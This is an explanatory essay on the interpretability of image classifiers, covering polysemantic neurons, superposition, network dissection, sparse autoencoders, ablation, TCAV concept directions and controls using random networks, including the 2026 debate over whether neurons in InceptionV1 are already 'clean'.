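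*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that single neurons have meanings to the early 1950s, when neuroscientists began to find cells that fire for simple stimuli such as a dot on a contrasting background. The paper also notes that many neurons, in brains and in classifiers, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

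### Why the rectifier makes the axes special

If a layer passed its vector $h$ straight to the next layer's weights $W$, with no rectifier, no direction would be special. One could apply any rotation $Q$ to the vector and undo it in the weights:

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$$

All later values in the network would stay the same, so nothing in training would push a feature onto an axis rather than between two axes.

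The rectifier breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two filters give the sums (1, −1). The rectifier turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the rectifier doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor are the only invertible linear changes that can be made before the rectifier and undone after it without affecting the result.

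A layer can therefore cut off weak or negative evidence for a feature without affecting other features only if that feature has an axis to itself. Klindt and colleagues mention this as the usual explanation for why training produces any interpretable neurons. It is a reason to expect some features to lie on the axes, but it doesn't guarantee one feature per axis.

### Three features in two neurons

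A layer might also need to represent more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving features overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: a car gives (1, 0), a horse (0, 1) and a cat (1, 1). Neuron 1 is then polysemantic, since it responds to both cars and cats. Three neurons in the next layer can still tell the animals and the car apart:

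| Patch | Activation vector | Car: max(0, h₁ − h₂) | Horse: max(0, h₂ − h₁) | Cat: max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and horse | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the drawback of this arrangement. A patch with a car and a horse in it has the same vector as a cat, so the next layer mistakes it for a cat. If each feature appears independently in 1% of patches, a car and a horse appear together in only one patch in 10,000, while one in 100 contains a cat. If each appeared in 30% of patches, the two would appear together in 9% of them, and the errors would be too frequent for the arrangement to be worthwhile. Superposition therefore makes sense for rare features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that very small networks learn such arrangements. When features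 were rare enough, the networks fitted five of them into two dimensions, with the directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

The toy layer of edge filters also produces the vector (1, 1) for a corner. This isn't superposition, because a corner consists of a vertical and a horizontal edge, and each neuron still represents only one of them. So the same arrangement of points can come from two neurons that each represent one feature and are active together, or from two neurons that share an unrelated third feature. Much of the evidence about superposition in image classifiers is ambiguous in this way.

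### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues made the first large count of interpretable neurons in their 2017 paper *Network Dissection*. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked where more than a thousand concepts appeared, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region above that level.

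If $M_k(x)$ is this region for neuron $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that people had labelled with concept $c$, the match between them is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the area the regions share, divided by the area they cover together. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If it passed for several concepts, it got the label with the highest score.

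The threshold is low. Suppose cats cover 1% of the total image area. A neuron whose marked region covers 0.5% would pass as a cat detector if about 12% of that region lay on cats, and the other 88% could lie on anything else. A network could therefore have many detectors and still have widespread polysemanticity, which the single labels would hide.

The rotation test is more informative. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, and their CKA score would be 1, so the loss comes entirely from moving the axes. This is good evidence that the axes are special in a trained network. Neurons match concepts much better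 than random directions do, though carefully chosen directions might match them better still.

### Curve detectors and the cat–car neuron

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a series of detailed studies of individual neurons in InceptionV1 and the weights that connect them, which they called circuits. The best evidence that a neuron can stand for one thing came from a family of neurons that respond to curved lines. *Curve Detectors* (2020) concludes that these neurons have no meaningful secondary function and that together they cover every orientation of a curve.

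That conclusion rests on example images that the researchers sorted by level of activation, not just those that excited the neurons most. This matters because a second function could easily appear only in the weaker responses. They found that weak responses came from things like edges and angles, which partly resemble a curve. A second function would have to be rare for this kind of search to miss it.

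The most famous polysemantic neuron also comes from the same project. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes its description as a neuron for "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Olah and Cammarata had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition: the network had a clean car detector, but then apparently stored "car" in neurons that mainly detected dogs, where a later layer could recover it.

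These were a few cases from a network with thousands of neurons, picked because they were striking. Many researchers still found them persuasive, and much of the field moved from studying individual neurons to looking for better directions in activation space.

### Better directions between the axes

Klindt and colleagues tested whether such directions exist in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used an early layer with 256 neurons and averaged each neuron's activations over all positions. They then ran k-means on the resulting vectors, grouping them by angle, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images with the highest activation along it and measured how alike those images were. A neuron that responds to both cars and cats would get a low score because its top images have little in common.

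The researchers took their measure of similarity from another network and checked it against human judgments from earlier experiments. In those experiments, people saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then guessed which of two new images would also activate it. The measure predicted people's choices moderately well in early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so the main experiments use layers near the input.

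The k-means directions scored higher than the neurons, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them. They also beat the directions from PCA and a small sparse autoencoder. The advantage was largest when the researchers compared images by colour and smaller when they compared them by class.

The comparison somewhat favours k-means, though. The algorithm groups images with similar vectors, so we'd expect the images nearest a group's centre to look similar, whereas nobody selected the neurons for this property. A cluster of blue pictures could also get a high score even if no later layer used the direction of its centre.

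Even if later layers use these directions, the directions need not be in superposition. Klindt and colleagues found that sparse combinations of neurons can be easier to interpret than the individual neurons in them, and called this "feature synergy". The toy layer's corner, the direction (1, 1), would be an example. It is perfectly interpretable, and so are the axes on either side of it.

### What sparse autoencoders add

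K-means assigns each image to one group, but a patch usually contains several features at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It computes a strength $f_i$ for each direction and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, usually with a fixed length of 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

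$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes using many directions or using them strongly. The list can contain many more directions than there are neurons, which makes the method suitable for finding features in superposition.

In the example with the car, the horse and the cat, suppose the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the cat's vector, (1, 1), from one unit of "car" and one of "horse", for a total strength of 2, or from 1.41 units of the third direction. Training favors the smaller total, so the autoencoder correctly gives cats a feature of their own.

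It would do the same for the toy layer's corner, because a third direction for corners lowers the penalty even though both neurons already have a clear meaning. Ordinary combinations can therefore produce features off the axes, so finding one with a sparse autoencoder is only weak evidence for superposition.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations of the known curve neurons. This is compatible with the claim that those neurons cover every orientation, because a curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons would partly excite both, and the autoencoder can give that combination its own direction. The new detectors make the curve family more complete, but they are more like the corner example above than the cat example, since the features on either side of them are also curves.

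Gorton also found that some polysemantic neurons split into parts that were easier to interpret. This is harder to dismiss, although a split has more than one possible cause. An autoencoder takes in the whole activation vector, which also reflects the fur that appears with a cat and the headlights that appear with a car. It could therefore make separate features for cats and cars even if both excited a shared neuron for the same reason.

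### The cat–car neuron as a V-shape detector

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the earlier interpretation of both cases. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

Its best-known example is the cat–car neuron, number 55 in block 4e. Cammarata now describes it as a detector for V shapes, which occur in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also excite it, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

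The newsletter thezvi quotes a broader claim from the essay, that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such "pose neurons", each responding to one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If so, many neurons look polysemantic only because people describe them with nouns, such as "cat or car", instead of describing the shared pose, such as "something pointed, facing this way".

Storing a car feature in dog neurons, as the car-to-dog circuit is thought to do, is useful only if a later neuron recovers it. In the two-neuron example, the car neuron in the next layer does this with weights of 1 and −1, which cancel the cat. Cammarata reports that no neuron in InceptionV1 reads out the supposed car combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The dog neurons may instead respond to something that dogs and cars share. This is a direct objection to the original interpretation,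 but one failed example can't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

The essay proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why some neurons have several meanings. In this account, a neuron starts with one pattern during training and adds others, each close to something it already detects. Cammarata's example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the original letters. The first and last patterns may have nothing obvious in common, but every step between them makes sense. Under superposition, by contrast, a network could group features in many almost equally good ways, so which ones share a neuron would be close to accidental.

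Cammarata concedes that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and blames the architecture and weak tools for examining it. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This result is less surprising in the last layer than it would be elsewhere, because block 5b has 1,024 neurons for the network's 1,000 classes, so there is little pressure for classes to share neurons.

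A more general test is to vary the size of the network. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, smaller networks should mix more unrelated features. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for particular cars. Retraining the original architecture again produced deep layers that were hard to interpret, but the least interpretable neurons turned out to have broadened to related features.

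These experiments are stronger evidence than the cat–car neuron because they concern whole networks, but they still depend on someone deciding that a neuron's responses belong together. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, though Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one thing.

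### How loose is "one meaning"?

This is also the main objection of Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The objection is reasonable because any two things have something in common. Cat faces and car fronts also share a rough left–right symmetry and a pair of round, bright spots, the eyes or the headlights. Someone who noticed the spots first might have called this a "paired lights" neuron. The V shape has the advantage of also fitting pool tables and bullet trains, which the other descriptions don't. It less obviously fits the cat legs in the original description.

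Some examples don't help to choose between the two readings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, but the old description fits this result too, because neither is a cat or a car. The article also includes another of Nanda's worries, that a good account of some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete one. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a blunter view from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

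Other groups have found some support for treating neurons as units, but only in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. On 23 November, Anthropic published a study of how neurons affect a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to a model's answer. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

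One of their neurons pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata similarly recommends thinking of neurons less as nouns than as gates that let some things through and keep others out.

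The 1% figure doesn't settle the dispute about InceptionV1. A neuron in a language model can add the same word for two unrelated reasons, as "John" shows, and Nanda and Cammarata disagree about whether that counts as one meaning. Also, the output of a middle-layer neuron in a classifier is a set of weights on the neurons of the next block, not words, and those neurons need interpreting too.

### One broad concept or several grouped ones?

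The two readings of the cat–car neuron make different predictions for images that separate the shape from the objects:

| Patch | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a pointed outline | Strong | Strong |
| Plain V drawn on grey | Strong | Weak |
| Corner of a pool table | Strong | Weak |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | Weak | Strong |
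| Car from the side, with no V | Weak | Strong |

The reported response to pool tables supports the V shape as at least part of the explanation. The last two rows could refute it. The neuron might well respond to any V, but more strongly if the V has fur. An experimenter could measure this mixture by showing the network many patches that vary the outline and the object independently, then working out how much each contributes to the response. The patches would need to resemble ordinary photographs, because a V on a plain background is unlike anything in ImageNet.

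Another test looks at the neuron's inputs. Before the rectifier, a neuron's value is a weighted sum, so one can list how much each earlier neuron contributes to it for a cat and for a car. Here are invented contributions from three earlier neurons:

| | V outline | Fur | Headlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concept, cat | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Broad concept, car | 1.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grouped concepts, cat | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
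| Grouped concepts, car | 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 |

The cosine similarity between the cat and car rows is 0.99 if the neuron has one broad concept, because the same inputs drive it in both cases, and 0.01 if it groups separate concepts. The test is only as reliable as the descriptions of the earlier neurons, but the similarity can be computed without them, which makes it harder to adjust the definition of "one meaning" afterwards.

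Goodfire has done something close to this in a language model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's responses into "modes" with similar circuits. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But the paper also says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the essay's title suggests. The method would be easier to apply to InceptionV1 in some ways, because that network is much smaller and its most disputed neuron is already known.

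Neither test distinguishes recursive generalization from superposition, because both allow a neuron to have separate groups of inputs. One way to distinguish them would be to retrain the network from different random weights. If the groupings are nearly accidental, a neuron for cat faces might also respond to cars in one network and to boats or bread in another. If they come from real similarities, the same combinations should recur. This would require many networks and a way of matching their neurons, but researchers could then count how often each combination recurs instead of arguing over whether cats resemble cars.

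### Reading a whole vector

The dispute matters less for methods that compare whole activation vectors than for methods that map single neurons. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the layouts of activation atlases, the branches in mapper graphs or the scores from CKA. An atlas would show a region of animal heads whether the network represented each head as a sum of neurons with one meaning each or as a direction in superposition. SemanticLens, by contrast, gives each neuron a single place on its map, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts could end up between them, near neurons that respond to neither.

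If Cammarata is right, a reader can interpret a vector one entry at a time. A large value for the V neuron means the patch contains something pointed, and the entries for fur or headlights indicate whether the patch shows a cat or a car. The V neuron would also bring the cat and car patches slightly closer together in activation space, and this closeness would reflect a real resemblance.

When features are in superposition, one neuron's activation is ambiguous without the others, and two activation vectors can be somewhat similar even if they share no features. This accidental similarity should usually be small. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, although rectified activations overlap more.

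Averaging the vectors from different patches of an image makes these confusions worse. In the two-neuron example, a photograph with a car on one side and a horse on the other has the patch vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the next layer handles correctly. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the direction of a cat. Anyone who studied the averaged vector, as Klindt and colleagues did with their ResNet-50, would wrongly find a cat in the picture, even though the network didn't find one in either patch.

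## Does the classifier use the structure found in its activations?

A pattern can be present in the activations without affecting the classifier's output. In ResNet-50, for example, averaging the last convolutional block's activations over positions gives 2,048 numbers per image, and the network computes 1,000 logits as weighted sums of these numbers. The logits can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any logit. If two groups of images differed only along one of these directions, a linear probe could separate them perfectly, but the network would give both groups the same scores.

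Earlier layers are harder to analyse because more rectifiers follow them, and it is again unclear whether the network uses the structure found there. For example, background patches separate by class in the mapper graphs of Purvine's group, but the network might make little use of backgrounds. To find out, researchers have to change the image or the activations and see whether the output changes.

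### Pasting a baseball into a picture of a whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used atlases to predict what would fool InceptionV1. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activation vectors by how much more they supported one class than the other. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a tile resembling a baseball was on the shark side. The researchers suspected that the network used one feature for both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

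A comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" showed noodles on the wok side, and pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan shifted the network's classification towards "wok". This mistake differs from the one with the baseball, which seems to excite a feature meant for something that looks similar. The network may recognise the noodles correctly and rely on them because they often appear with woks. According to OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlas, noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time, and some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

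In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, or 1 in 2 with the best choice of corner and size. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to check that the real ones weren't working just by covering the original object.

This is good evidence that an atlas can lead to correct predictions about a classifier's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a baseball changes thousands of activations and the test doesn't isolate the ones in the suspicious tile. Noise is also a weak control, since it resembles no object. Pasting in oranges or teapots would show whether baseballs in particular make the classifier mistake whales for sharks.

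Carter and colleagues concede that many class comparisons reveal no such patch, that many tiles don't work as patches, and that they tested only one network. Patches that software has optimized to fool a network are far more reliable. The ten patches therefore show that some of the atlas's features affect the output, but not how many do.

### Removing neurons

A more direct test is to remove a neuron by setting its activation to zero at every position. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to ask whether networks depend on neurons that respond mainly to one class. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

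$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or generating images that excite them, could be misleading.

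In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues showed that averaging over classes hides much of the damage from removing a neuron. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". A 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 23/365, or 0.06 points.

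For more than half of the neurons in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst of 365 class results will look bad partly by chance, but the damaged classes also matched what the neurons seemed to detect. Removing a waterfall neuron, for example, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also harmed "fountain" and "hot spring". Selectivity predicted this worst-case damage well, but not the damage to overall accuracy, so both groups' measurements can be right.

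*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem of chance by ranking the neurons on training images and measuring the damage on other images. It studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" appeared to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

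| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming the scene, all classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. This is strong evidence that the network uses these neurons, and that each class depends on a small group of them. It doesn't prove that the neurons' labels are right, because a "snow" neuron that responded to any large white area could be just as important for recognizing ski resorts.

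### What removal can miss

A neuron can look useless because another one does the same job. Suppose two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$ both detect snow, and later neurons combine them as

$$\max(0,\,a+b)-\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

Suppose a network has two snow detectors, both with an activation of 1, and the result computed from them is also 1. Removing either neuron leaves the result at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make it seem that the network doesn't use its snow detectors at all. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the two single removals added together, which suggests that real networks have this kind of redundancy.

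The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. A rectified neuron is often inactive, so zero may be more normal for it than a constant moderate response everywhere.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in single layers of a VGG-19 improved accuracy on some classes. This may be because the removed filters had supported competing classes.

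Removing selective neurons also can't show that a network had to learn them, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. The network may rely on them only because training happened to produce them. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalizing selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results show that networks don't need class-selective neurons, and that learning them can sometimes make a network worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also found that removing these neurons did more damage early in training than later.

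### Testing a concept's direction

Concepts that don't have a neuron to themselves may still have a direction in activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to test such directions, called TCAV. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction $v$. For each image of a class $c$, such as "zebra", the sensitivity to the concept is

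$$S = \nabla_h z_c \cdot v$$

The sensitivity $S$ is how quickly the zebra logit rises as the activations $h$ move in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive.

Even a random set of pictures gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In InceptionV1, "dotted" scored high for zebra images at block 4a but failed this test. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and women for aprons, the last of which is an undesirable association.

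"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also reports a test of TCAV on networks whose behaviour could be checked. Four networks were trained on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions such as "cab" written on them, each with a different share of misleading captions. Removing the captions from test images showed whether a network had relied on them. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and for cucumbers, whether they did so varied by network. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. When 50 people tried to judge whether a network relied on the picture or the caption from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class's score, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as guessing.

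However, the direction that best separates two sets of pictures may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one neuron responds to both stripes and brightness, and another only to brightness:

| Picture | Without stripes | With stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bright | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Adding stripes to an image always adds (1, 0) to the activations. But the linear classifier that separates the columns with the widest margin has the direction (0.71, −0.71), because subtracting the second neuron cancels out brightness. If a class's logit is $h_1 + 2h_2$, its gradient is (1, 2). The sensitivity is then 1 in the true direction and 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71 in the linear classifier's direction. Under TCAV, stripes would count against the class in every image, even though adding them always raises the logit.

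Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Navigating Neural Space* and propose using the difference between the two sets' average activations instead, which is (1, 0) in the example. They tested both methods on images of artificial birds. One body part, such as the wings or beak, defined each class and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of averages revealed this dependence perfectly, while directions from linear classifiers understated it. In ResNet-18, every method got a perfect score. However, if the striped pictures were also brighter on average, the difference of averages would mix brightness into the direction for stripes.

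TCAV only estimates the effect of a tiny change, so Pahde and colleagues also tried changing the network. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, which encouraged networks to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. They then continued training with a penalty on $S^2$, to make the output insensitive to the timestamp direction. These are the results for ResNet-18:

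| Penalized direction | Accuracy, no timestamps | Accuracy, timestamp on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 54% |
| From a standard linear classifier | 82% | 59% |
| Difference of averages | 76% | 73% |

The improvement from 54% to 73% is good evidence that the network had used this direction, or something close to it. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 8 points, so the penalty probably suppressed useful information too. That drop was smaller for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, though EfficientNet-B0's accuracy with timestamps rose only from 55% to 61%.

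Concept directions have other problems, however researchers find them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that they can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the picture. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticizes the final score for counting only whether each sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10, so a small change in the direction can change the score a lot.

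### Would an untrained network show the same structure?

Another useful control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. This can show whether a structure comes from training, but not whether the trained network uses it.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* looked for responses to faces in 100 randomly initialised AlexNets. It counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. An average of 250 of these units per network, about 0.6%, responded significantly more to faces than to other images. So finding a few face-selective units in a trained network isn't enough to show that the network learned to detect faces.

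A small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows how easy it is to miss this kind of structure by eye. A t-SNE map of cats and cars looked shapeless for an untrained network and showed two clumps after training. But the nearest neighbour on the map had the right class 62% of the time before training and 78% after. Guessing would give about 50%, so random filters alone achieved over two fifths of the trained network's improvement over guessing.

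Training makes a clear difference across a larger set of models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the last hidden layers of 162 vision models, 99 of them convolutional, on 22,248 photographs of objects. The study split each model's table of similarities between images into 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Scores for trained models reached 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks scored near the bottom.

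The dimensions that trained models share are therefore mostly a result of training, but this doesn't show that they matter more for classification. Dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to that model's similarity table as the shared ones did, and differences in performance didn't explain which models had more shared dimensions.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear model could reconstruct the patch of activations entering a layer from the layer's output vector in nine convolutional classifiers, including InceptionV1 and ResNet-18. In most of them, the share of variance the model could recover fell from almost 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, counting only filters wider than one position.

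The loss depended more consistently on how far a layer compresses its input than on its depth. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave the same patches to a layer with random weights, the difference from the trained layer varied between architectures. Much of the loss may therefore come from compressing a large patch into a short vector, rather than from the networks learning to discard more and more detail.

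The strongest reason for caution comes from a study of language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, then scored how well the description predicted the feature's responses to other text. In many settings, random and trained models scored similarly, especially the larger models. A control that replaced each word's vector with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

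But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, later features still mostly responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve or even strengthen.

Photographs also contain recurring patterns such as edges and patches of sky, so a sparse autoencoder might find readable features in an InceptionV1 with random weights too. Branches in mapper graphs and tidy regions in atlases might also appear with random weights. Repeating each analysis on a random network would take little compute compared with training a new classifier.

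### What adversarial images do to the activations

An adversarial image is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. These images are useful here because the classifier's output changes while the visible content stays the same.

Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so that their VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and those for beds, heads and sofas responded more in places where the picture contained no beds, heads or sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the neurons that changed most were the ones that removal had shown to be important for the original or the new class. This different kind of test supports the removal results.

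Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They treated the whole network as a graph and gave each connection a strength, the size of the activation times the weight:

$$\phi(u,v) = |w_{u\to v}\,h_u|$$

Gebhart and colleagues added the connections from strongest to weakest and used persistent homology to record which groups of connected neurons formed and how long each lasted before merging with another. Unlike the point clouds in earlier sections, this record describes the response to a single image. If an adversarial image imitated its new class, the connections it introduced should be typical of ordinary images of that class. They found no such match and concluded that the changes disrupt the original image's structure without adding the structure of the new class.

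The two results may be compatible. Bau's group looked at one late layer, where evidence for the wrong class must build up before the output can change, while Gebhart's graphs covered every layer, including early ones that may hardly respond to the new class. The networks also differed greatly. Most of Gebhart's experiments used four-layer networks with three filters in each convolutional layer, trained on small pictures of digits or clothes, although an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

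Gebhart and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on these graphs. It recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of the adversarial images, all of which the network had misclassified. The activations contained information about the right answer that the network's output didn't reflect. But the graphs include the connections from the input pixels, and the pixels had barely changed. A classifier trained on the raw pixels might do just as well, so it would be the natural baseline for judging how much of the recovered information comes from the network's own features.
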